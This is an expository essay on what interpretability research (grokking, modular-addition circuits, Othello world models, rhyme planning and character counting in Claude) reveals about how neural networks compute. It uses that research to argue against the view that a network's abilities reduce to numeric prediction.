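Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network relied increasingly on rotation for the training pairs, but the loss did not show this change. Someone who knew only that the network had minimised its training error could not tell whether it had memorised a list or learned to add.

### Why the network stopped memorising

Memorising and adding both give almost no training error, so something other than the error must favour adding. In this experiment it was largely weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Adding by rotation gets the same answers with smaller parameters than memorising does. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions.

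This is an example of inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Weight decay is only one source of it. Power and colleagues trained their division network without weight decay, and it still generalised, though very late. On another task, the network needed less than half as many examples with weight decay as with most of the other changes they tried.

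The delay also depends on the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues saw no delay when they used enough training pairs. On the task that Power and colleagues timed, when the training data covered 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table lengthened the typical wait for generalisation by 40% to 50%. On a more complicated formula, their networks only memorised the training data, even when it covered 95% of the table.

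*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2023 explanation of grokking by Varma and colleagues. In their account, weight decay favours a general mechanism over a memorising one if the general mechanism can reach a low loss with smaller parameters. They correctly predicted from this that grokking can also reverse. If training continues on too few examples, memorising them takes smaller parameters than the general mechanism does, and the network loses its ability on new examples.

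A network's starting values also affect when it generalizes. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) compared networks by the overall size of their parameters. Training loss was low over a wide range of sizes, but test loss was low only in a narrower range. A network that starts with large parameters can therefore fit its training data first and reach the narrower range much later, a delay known as grokking. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

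Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other statistical models. They suggest that it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the influence of starting values down to single neurons. He, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. After training, each neuron used one of 11 possible frequencies. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that the frequency that happens to start out strongest and best aligned between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate that neuron. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the neurons that share a frequency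 have evenly spaced phases, so their errors cancel.

He et al. divide grokking into a memorising stage and two later stages, in which weight decay removes the remaining noise and refines the frequencies. They describe the whole process as a competition between loss minimisation and weight decay.

### Clocks and pizzas

Testing a network on every pair of inputs would show whether it adds or has memorised its training data, but not how it adds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that networks with perfect accuracy did not all use the same method.

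Some networks used the rotation method, which the researchers call the clock. Others used a method called the pizza, which relies on the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 7 and 8 is at 225 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The point halfway between 1 and 2 is at 45 degrees, and doubling that also gives 3 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint.

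This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 positions no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still produce weak scores:

clock score = cos(A + B − C)

pizza score = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

On the 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and so do 5 and 10, but the extra factor is 0.97 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second. The researchers looked for this factor in a network's scores by keeping only one of its circles at a time. The pizza formula then explained over 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three, because combining circles reduces the errors that come from using one alone, as with the five frequencies in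 the earlier network.

The architecture largely determines which method a network learns. The clock method requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced attention with a fixed average over positions, the networks switched sharply from clock to pizza, at a point that depended on their width. Only about a third of the one-layer networks used circles. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and those methods remain mostly unexplained.

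Whether the clock and the pizza count as different methods depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about finding a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. In a pizza network from the earlier study, one group of neurons responds to numbers about four apart. That narrows the answer to a few candidates, and groups with different spacings narrow it further. The clock networks show the same pattern.

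So there may be a general description that fits both methods but not a network that has memorised the whole table.

### Language models with nearly the same loss

Modular addition is an artificial task with very little data, whereas a language model trains on a vast range of text, which might leave less room for different solutions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Nexus* by changing only the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. They trained models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters using a standard optimiser, AdamW, and then using their addition to it, also called Nexus.

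Ordinary training calculates the gradients for several batches of text at the same parameter values and combines them into one step. Nexus makes a temporary copy of the model and takes a small step with it on each batch in turn, so each gradient depends on the steps before it. It then updates the real model using the copy's total movement in place of the gradient. This favours parameters at which different kinds of text produce similar gradients.

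The largest models had almost the same pretraining loss but different test scores.

| Measure (3 billion parameters) | AdamW | AdamW with Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 44 | 59 |
| MATH, harder mathematics (%) | 32 | 40 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 43 | 47 |
| GPQA, science questions (%) | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| Average of eight tests (%) | 37.1 | 40.3 |

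The improvement on GSM8K is 15 percentage points, or about a third more correct answers. The OpenAI models with nearly equal pretraining losses but different capabilities also differed in their later reinforcement learning. The models in the GSM8K comparison had no reinforcement learning, so the difference between them must come from pretraining.

The GSM8K result is fragile, though. Under a different schedule for reducing the step size, the model trained with AdamW alone scored 60% and the Nexus model 59%. Their scores were also about equal when mathematics made up 70% of the training text. All the GSM8K scores are whole percentages, which suggests that the test had about 100 questions and that each score could be several points off.

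The average over the eight tests is better evidence. Nexus raised it by 2.4 points under the other schedule and by about 3 points in two repeated runs of each 3-billion-parameter model. The gain was only 0.8 points for the smallest models and increased with model size.

On text from the tests, the Nexus model's average loss was 1.601, compared with 1.633 for the other model. A defender of step 3 could therefore reply that perhaps error does determine ability if it is measured on the right text. The GSM8K results are hard to reconcile with that reply. Under one schedule, Nexus lowered the loss on GSM8K text by 0.032 and raised accuracy by 15 points. Under the other, it lowered that loss by 0.043, yet accuracy fell by a point. Even if the reply is right, training minimised the loss on the pretraining text, not on the tests, and the pretraining loss did not determine the difference in ability.

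Other evidence suggests that pretraining loss is usually a good guide to average test performance. Chen and colleagues trained a model with Muon, another recent optimiser. At equal pretraining loss, the model's average loss on the test tasks was almost the same as with AdamW. They cite work by Wen and colleagues that suggests the same for similar optimisers. Muon's better test results seem to come mainly from its lower pretraining loss. Developers who use only such optimisers could therefore predict average performance from pretraining loss fairly well. These predictions would depend on the optimisers having similar inductive biases, and Nexus has a different one.

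Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, also compared networks at matched training loss. The overall step size mattered little, but a setting that controls how much the step size varies between parameters did matter, because it changed which parts of the network were corrected. In an image classifier, the same setting affected which pictures stayed difficult. Higher values reduced the loss on most pictures but could increase it on the hardest ones.

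### Two networks that draw the same skull

The language models gave different answers on the tests, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines two networks with practically the same output for every input. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Running either network on every pixel produces a picture of a skull, so the picture shows everything the network does.

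The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15. The software then varied the networks behind those pictures to produce the next set. Nobody set out to breed a skull. For the second network, the researchers used gradient descent to train the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to copy the skull.

In a network this simple, one can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the mouth and the eyes. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

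The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to any recognisable feature and usually break its symmetry. They chose the examples to show both networks at their best and published the results for all the weights.

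Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation "fractured", because the network handles the two halves of the face separately, and "entangled", because one weight affects several unrelated features. Both networks draw this skull equally well, but the difference in organisation would matter for learning something new, since a single change in the Picbreeder network can produce another plausible face.

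The comparison covers only a few pictures, and the Picbreeder networks are hardly typical, because people had selected them over many generations. Gradient descent may not be the cause of the difference, since in an earlier study, evolving networks towards a fixed target picture also produced much more bloated networks than the originals.

The researchers only suggest that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-3 attempted each question only three times, so this is weak evidence about its internal organisation, and GPT-4 answers such questions correctly.

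Thomas (2025) goes further in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, arguing that minimising prediction error systematically produces fractured representations. His theoretical argument relies on the freedom to rearrange a network's internal variables without changing its output. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the output the same. This freedom explains why low error permits a disorganised network, but not why training should always produce one. The transformers that tracked five hidden processes are a counterexample, since ordinary next-token training gave them a well-separated representation.

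### Whether the other causes are numbers too

A deflationist can accept all these results and reply that the additional causes are also numerical. The network receives the training pairs as numbers, and its starting values are numbers too. Weight decay has a numerical value, and engineers can write down the architecture as a list of sizes and operations. Together with the order of the data and any random draws, these facts determine whether a network memorises or adds, and whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The results therefore don't affect step 5 of Kim's argument, that the numbers and rules determine the capacity.

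The deflationist could also try to include weight decay in the error. In the simplest version of gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to minimising

training error + constant × sum of the squared parameters

Training then minimises a single number, but the second term isn't an error, because it doesn't depend on whether any answer is right. Including it also doesn't account for the starting values or the optimiser, which can lead to different networks even when the quantity to minimise is the same.

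Anyone who gives this reply must therefore abandon part of step 3. Error minimisation contributes to the ability, but it can't explain why a network has that ability rather than a different one that would give the same error. An explanation of why the network learned to add has to include the amount of data, the pressure towards small parameters, and the arithmetical fact that numbers modulo 113 wrap around like positions on a circle. We can state each of these facts in numbers, but that doesn't show that the ability reduces to numeric prediction, because we can also state the facts that explain an eclipse in numbers.

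Kim's legal conclusion holds up better. Engineers choose the data, the architecture, the optimiser and the weight decay, so these findings give a court more human decisions to examine. But the engineers may not know what their choices will produce. Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer their trained network to find out how it added.

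## What researchers have found inside trained networks

Nanda and colleagues could work out how their network did addition because it was tiny and did nothing else. Other researchers have looked for the same kind of explanation in larger networks, including commercial language models. They mostly look for internal representations, which are patterns of activity that carry information about something and that the network uses to produce its output. Researchers need separate evidence that a pattern carries the information and that the network uses it.

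### Reading a network's activity and changing it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activity, leaving the network unchanged. If a probe can predict which squares of a game board are occupied from the activity in one layer, then that activity carries the information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, one can estimate a car's speed from the noise of its tyres, but muffling the tyres won't slow the car. A powerful probe may also calculate the answer itself from raw information that the network never put together.

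An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers change the network's activity partway through a run and check how the output changes. In activation patching, for example, they run the network on two inputs and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. This gives stronger evidence than a probe does, but the output has to change in the specific way the hypothesis predicts, because a large enough disturbance will change almost any output.

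### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods in *Emergent World Representations* on an eight-layer transformer they had trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have changed several times.

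The network received only sequences of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can choose. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained it again, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

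They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates at the best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum for each answer) | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (a small two-layer network) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

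Probes did much better than guessing even on the untrained network, because random parameters preserve some information about the moves. A probe's score on a trained network therefore means little unless it is compared with the score on an untrained one.

Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output indicated that one square had changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 wrong moves, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. In another 1,000 cases, they used boards that no legal game can produce, and the adjustment reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from examples of them in its training data.

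Linear probes had performed poorly because of how the board's squares were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe can read the board if the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. The network predicts the moves of both players in turn, so the same disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. With this labelling, adding a simple vector to the network's activity was enough to control its moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that a linear probe works even on a single-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

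*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the interventions to confirm that the board representation causes the network's choices, whereas Krakauer and colleagues call the causal evidence weak. That verdict seems too harsh, given the fall from 2.68 errors to 0.12. They are more persuasive when they cite a study that describes the network's internal model of the board as a large "bag of heuristics", or many narrow rules for particular patterns of moves. Editing the board representation shows that later layers use it, but not how earlier layers compute it.

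### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

The earlier example of a network that learned the law of gravitation from the positions of planets was hypothetical. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a real transformer, with 109 million parameters, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance.

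The researchers reasoned that someone who knows Newton's law of gravitation can work out forces from very little information. So they trained the network a little more to output the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. It predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used software that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all nonsensical. In one of them, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and not on distance. When they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

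Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello moves. When they trained one further to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. They conclude that such networks recover "enough of" the board to find the next legal move. This result is compatible with the earlier editing experiments, which measured success by legal moves. A network can hold information about the whole board and still not rely on it when learning a new task from a few examples.

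In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to how positions were encoded. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network started with no information about which positions were close together. In the trained network, Liu's group found only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a blurred cloud, and without accurate distances the network could hardly calculate gravity.

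They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the transformers could use, and probed them for forces and for the measurements of the planet's elliptical orbit.

| Past positions available | Fit of the probe for force (R²) | Fit of the probe for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
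| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that saw two positions in an orbit seemed to calculate forces, as Newton did. One that saw 100 seemed to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Johannes Kepler had done earlier. The networks that saw more positions predicted orbits more accurately, so in this experiment the most accurate networks were not the ones that seemed to use the deeper physical law.

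This evidence comes only from probes. In the simulated data, the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input, so a probe might find the force in a network that never uses it. But the reply does show that the original failure depended on choices about the input, not on a general limit of transformers. For the network that Vafa's group trained, "just curve fitting" still looks like a fair description.

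### Where a model settles on a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the researchers' employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because they take part in many unrelated operations, so the researchers trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activity using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given output, the researchers traced which features had influenced which others, then tested this account by changing the same features in the original model.

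In the researchers' simplest example, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". They traced the path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like", which leads towards a comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They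 then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

Claude was still producing one token at a time, but it chose the early words partly based on a word it had not yet written. The researchers found features for such a word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the replacement model lacked features for the other words, or Claude doesn't always plan.

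The most informative follow-up, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), looked for the same rhyme planning in three families of open models at more than ten sizes. Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activity at the newline, and in the largest model of each family, this activity contained clear information about the word. They then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. If the model was relying on a plan at the newline, its second line should have switched to the new rhyme.

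| Model | Information about the rhyme at the newline | Effect of patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | New rhyme in 63% of lines |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost none |

In Qwen and Llama, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, so these models use that word directly when they need the rhyme. The information at the newline is present but unused. In Gemma, the last word mattered only in the early layers, and from about layer 30 the model relied on the newline. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer from the last word to the newline to five attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. Changing only the part of their output that came from the last word produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines. Patching up to three heads had almost no effect. The patching results come from only five pairs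 of prompts, and the success rate varied between 40% and 90% across pairs.

Other work suggests that planning comes in degrees. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Hanna and Ameisen, reports that strengthening the features for a new rhyme changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But the words before the new rhyme did not adapt to it. When the researchers gave the model those words without strengthening any features, it usually returned to the original rhyme. These models represented a rhyme in advance but did not choose words that led up to it, whereas Claude did so with "like".

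*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested small open models on 444 pairs of prompts and 8,640 lines and found no plan at the newline. These models chose the rhyme when they wrote it. Injected features had their effect at a single position, but any injected pattern had the most influence there, so an effect confined to one position is weaker evidence of a plan than it first appears. The study suggests that planning may begin somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma with 27 billion parameters uses the newline and Llama with 70 billion does not.

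### Counting characters to end a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, examines line-break prediction, which is more obviously a case of next-token prediction than planning a rhyme is. Many documents in the pretraining data, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited length, so a model must predict where the lines break in order to predict the next token.

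In one test text, lines are limited to 50 characters, and the last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten more with its space and full stop, so the right next token is a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. A person can see the line's length on the page, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token has. Claude 3.5 Haiku still learned the limit from the text. For limits from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

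The researchers found that it does this in several steps.

1. Attention heads in the first layers estimate how many characters the current line has. They start from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and correct for long and short tokens.
2. Other heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left.
3. Later layers combine the room left with the length of the likely next word. If the word is too long, they raise the probability of a newline.

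The activity that represents the character count follows a twisting curve through six dimensions, with ten overlapping features spread along it. A linear probe could predict the count from this activity with an R² of 0.985, but that result does not show that the model stores the count as a single quantity that grows along the line. A curve can keep 150 counts distinct without very large values. It also allows the comparison in the second step, because a head can rotate the curve for the current count to line up, slightly offset, with the curve for the line length. The match is then strongest shortly before the end of the line. A single head's output would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

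Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the model's internal activity. Removing the six-dimensional part of the activity greatly increased the loss, but only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminium text, they replaced the pattern for 42 characters with the average pattern for other counts, and the model changed its prediction about the line break.

The researchers also used this account to design an illusion. Some of the counting heads respond to the string "@@", which marks a new section in a listing of code changes. The researchers inserted it into the aluminium text without changing the line's length. The heads then attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and the model failed to predict the next newline, which it had previously given a 79% probability. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most disrupted the prediction only moderately, and the most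 disruptive were mainly symbols used in code.

The researchers did not find out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines or how it handles words made of several tokens. Still, the model needs character counts to predict a single token correctly, and those counts appear in neither the input nor the output.

### Adding with many narrow rules

The clearest evidence of untidy mechanisms comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, argues that language models solve sums with a "bag of heuristics". The researchers classified individual neurons by the rules they seem to follow. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the answers 5, 005 and 05, and they assigned it two rules, one about the digits of the result and one about results from 4 to 6. No such neuron can add by itself, and on this account a correct answer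 comes from many narrow rules that each make some answers more likely.

Later work confirms that language models don't add the way children learn to, but it also found more order in how they do it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer and arrives at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table and gives a last digit of 5 for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

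Neither path is enough alone, but together they give the exact answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. This is a general method for adding two numbers, though it is built from rules of thumb. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The trace of its activity contained no such step, so asking a model how it calculates can't replace examining its activity.

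The same table entry was active in texts that contain no plus sign, which would not happen if the network had only memorised a list of sums. It helped to predict the end time of an observation in a table of astronomical measurements. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to predict the year 1995, because adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

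Gurnee and colleagues cite several other studies in which language models arrange numbers along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. A number's position around the helix can encode a repeating property like its last digit, while its position along the helix encodes its size. This arrangement resembles the rotation method for modular addition, and it could explain how a model stores the information that both of Claude's paths need. The narrow rules and the smoother geometry may describe the same activity at different levels of detail.

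### How much the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published examples are successes, and even in these the researchers explain only a small part of the model's activity. Their replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so they can't use it to explain why the original model attends to one word instead of another. Because of these limits, the interventions on the original model matter a great deal. Keller and Eisenmann, who reviewed the field in July 2026, consider it still far from explaining everything language models do.

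The results also depend on what researchers decide to look for. A linear probe failed on Othello because it was trained to distinguish black from white. Gurnee's group first tried to explain line breaks with probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they had not yet separated the current line's length from the length limit. They identified the right quantities only with the help of features, which an algorithm had found without being given specific quantities to look for. Researchers still have to interpret the features. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated part of the work on open models and found similar features for position, but the software-assigned labels often missed their role in counting.

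Krakauer and colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion from the same research. Lindsey's group reported "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. Krakauer's group compares this to the cartoonist Rube Goldberg's machines, which perform trivial tasks in absurdly many steps. In their view, intelligence means doing more with less, by finding a few compact ideas that explain many things. A system with many special-purpose mechanisms can be highly capable without being intelligent, as a calculator is.

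Some of the complexity researchers find may come from their tools. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax." Their features broke the character count into many pieces with many interactions, which they could later replace with one curve and a few rotations. But a count is easy to define, and they still had only the features to describe the parts of the model that choose the next word. Nobody yet knows how much of the remaining complexity comes from the models and how much from the way researchers describe them.

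### The mapping and how a network computes it

The Othello board, the planned rhyme and the character count are all patterns of numbers, so these results don't affect step 5 of Kim's argument, that a network's numbers and rules determine what it does.

Step 4 is harder to defend. The Othello network produced 60 probabilities both before and after training, so describing what it gained requires specifying which mapping from moves to probabilities it learned. The shortest description of that mapping refers to discs, colours and the rules of the game.

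The experiments also describe how a network computes its mapping, which has testable consequences. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B can both complete a rhyming couplet, but a change at the newline alters only Gemma's completion. Two characters from a code listing can make Claude miss the end of a line. Someone who knew only that these models output probabilities for the next token would have no reason to expect either result.

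These findings do not support enthusiasts in every case. One network tracks a game board closely enough for researchers to edit its representation of the board, while another predicts orbits without having learned a consistent law of force. Claude adds numbers without relying on a memorised list of sums or the method taught in schools. All of these networks learned by minimising prediction error, and researchers had to examine each model on the specific task to find out what it had learned. Kim concedes that people have limited insight into how a network's numbers translate into meaning, but researchers have now worked out part of that translation for a few tasks, in models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

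## Whether a description in numbers replaces other explanations

Step 5 of Kim's argument is the claim that facts about the parts determine the network's capacity and can also fully explain it. Kim distinguishes this explanatory reductionism from ontological reductionism, the view that a phenomenon at the level of the whole is only the parts arranged in a certain way, with no new forces at work.

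Her evidence is that each layer's computation determines the next, which supports ontological reductionism. She then says this is "consistent with" explanatory reductionism, and in the next paragraph she calls the capacity "reductively explainable". But evidence can be consistent with a claim without establishing it, just as a dark house doesn't establish that everyone is out, because they could be asleep.

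### What "reducible" can mean

At least four relations go by the name of reduction, and a network that adds three-digit numbers correctly can illustrate them.

Identity means that two names refer to one thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. A particular addition may well be identical with a particular series of multiplications on a chip. But the ability to add can't be identical with one network's parameters, because a network with quite different parameters can have the same ability.

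Determination runs in one direction. The parameters fix the fact that the network adds, but the fact that it adds doesn't fix the parameters.

Higher-level facts are derivable from lower-level ones if someone who knew the lower-level facts could work out the higher-level ones. This usually requires definitions, which philosophers call bridge principles, that link the terms used at the two levels. We can use a network's parameters and an input to calculate which token gets the highest score. To conclude that the network has added numbers, we also need to know which tokens stand for which numbers and what addition is, and a list of parameters doesn't include that information.

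To explain something is to say why it is so, usually by identifying what made the difference. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole's shadow is 10 metres long, we can derive that the pole is 10 metres tall, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. We can also explain something we couldn't have derived. A doctor may correctly explain that smoking caused a patient's lung cancer, although nobody could have derived from the smoking that this patient would get it.

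Kim's premises establish that lower-level facts determine higher-level ones. With suitable bridge principles, they also imply that the higher-level facts can be derived from the lower-level ones, even if the derivation requires running the network, as in weak emergence. They do not settle whether the derivation would explain anything.

### A peg and a cash register

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example of a derivation that explains badly in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975). A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, we could calculate every possible path of the particles in the peg and the board, and derive that none takes the peg through the round hole. Putnam prefers the explanation that both objects are rigid and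 the peg is too big for the round hole. For example, a peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch has a diagonal of about 1.33 inches.

The geometrical explanation works for a peg of wood, steel or plastic. The particle calculation would have to be redone for each material, and the length of the diagonal would be hard to pick out among a vast number of irrelevant facts.

For a single peg, the reductionist seems right that the particle calculation explains why it got stuck, only in more detail than anyone wants, and that our preference for short, general explanations is a fact about us. But Kim claims that lower-level explanations are exhaustive, and the calculation omits the fact that any rigid peg of that shape would also have got stuck. We could repeat the calculation for other pegs, but we would need the concept of shape to know which ones to group together.

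In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. The computational level concerns which problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level concerns how neurons or circuits carry these out.

Marr illustrated his three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. Addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, and paying for them in two piles should cost the same as paying for them together. At the algorithmic level, the machine may add decimal digits from right to left and carry. At the implementation level, it may use toothed wheels or transistors. A complete account of the wheels would not explain why a shop uses a machine that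 adds instead of one that multiplies.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* applies these levels to language models and puts next-token prediction at the computational level. It also claims that knowing the implementation does not determine the algorithm. As a claim about what people know, this fits the research on modular addition, where the researchers had all the parameters and still had to work out the method. It is doubtful as a claim about the systems themselves, since a full record of the implementation includes every step that takes place.

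Kim's description covers two of Marr's levels. Producing numeric predictions is an answer at the computational level, but one so general that every network would be solving the same problem. Her remarks about weighted sums and activation functions come close to the implementation level. She leaves out the algorithmic level, which is the subject of her own concession about black boxes.

### When the word "just" needs an argument

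Many people go further than Kim does in step 5 and conclude from a low-level description that a network can't have some more sophisticated ability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls this the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system can't model a cognitive capacity simply because we can describe its operations as statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

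In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner define the fallacy more narrowly, as inferring from a model's pretraining objective that it only predicts tokens and therefore can't reason. They argue that this inference ignores post-training and wrongly treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

Low-level descriptions can rule out abilities, but only with extra evidence, such as a proof. For example, there is a proof that the arithmetic of a single all-or-nothing neuron can't compute "one or the other but not both". Millière and Buckner mention similar proofs of limits on what transformers can compute without changes to their architecture or to the way people use them. No such limit follows from numeric output, which all networks share.

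Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call someone who argues this way a "just an X" sceptic. Their examples include the psychologist Gary Marcus, who called language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". They point out that Michael Jordan being a basketball player doesn't mean he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

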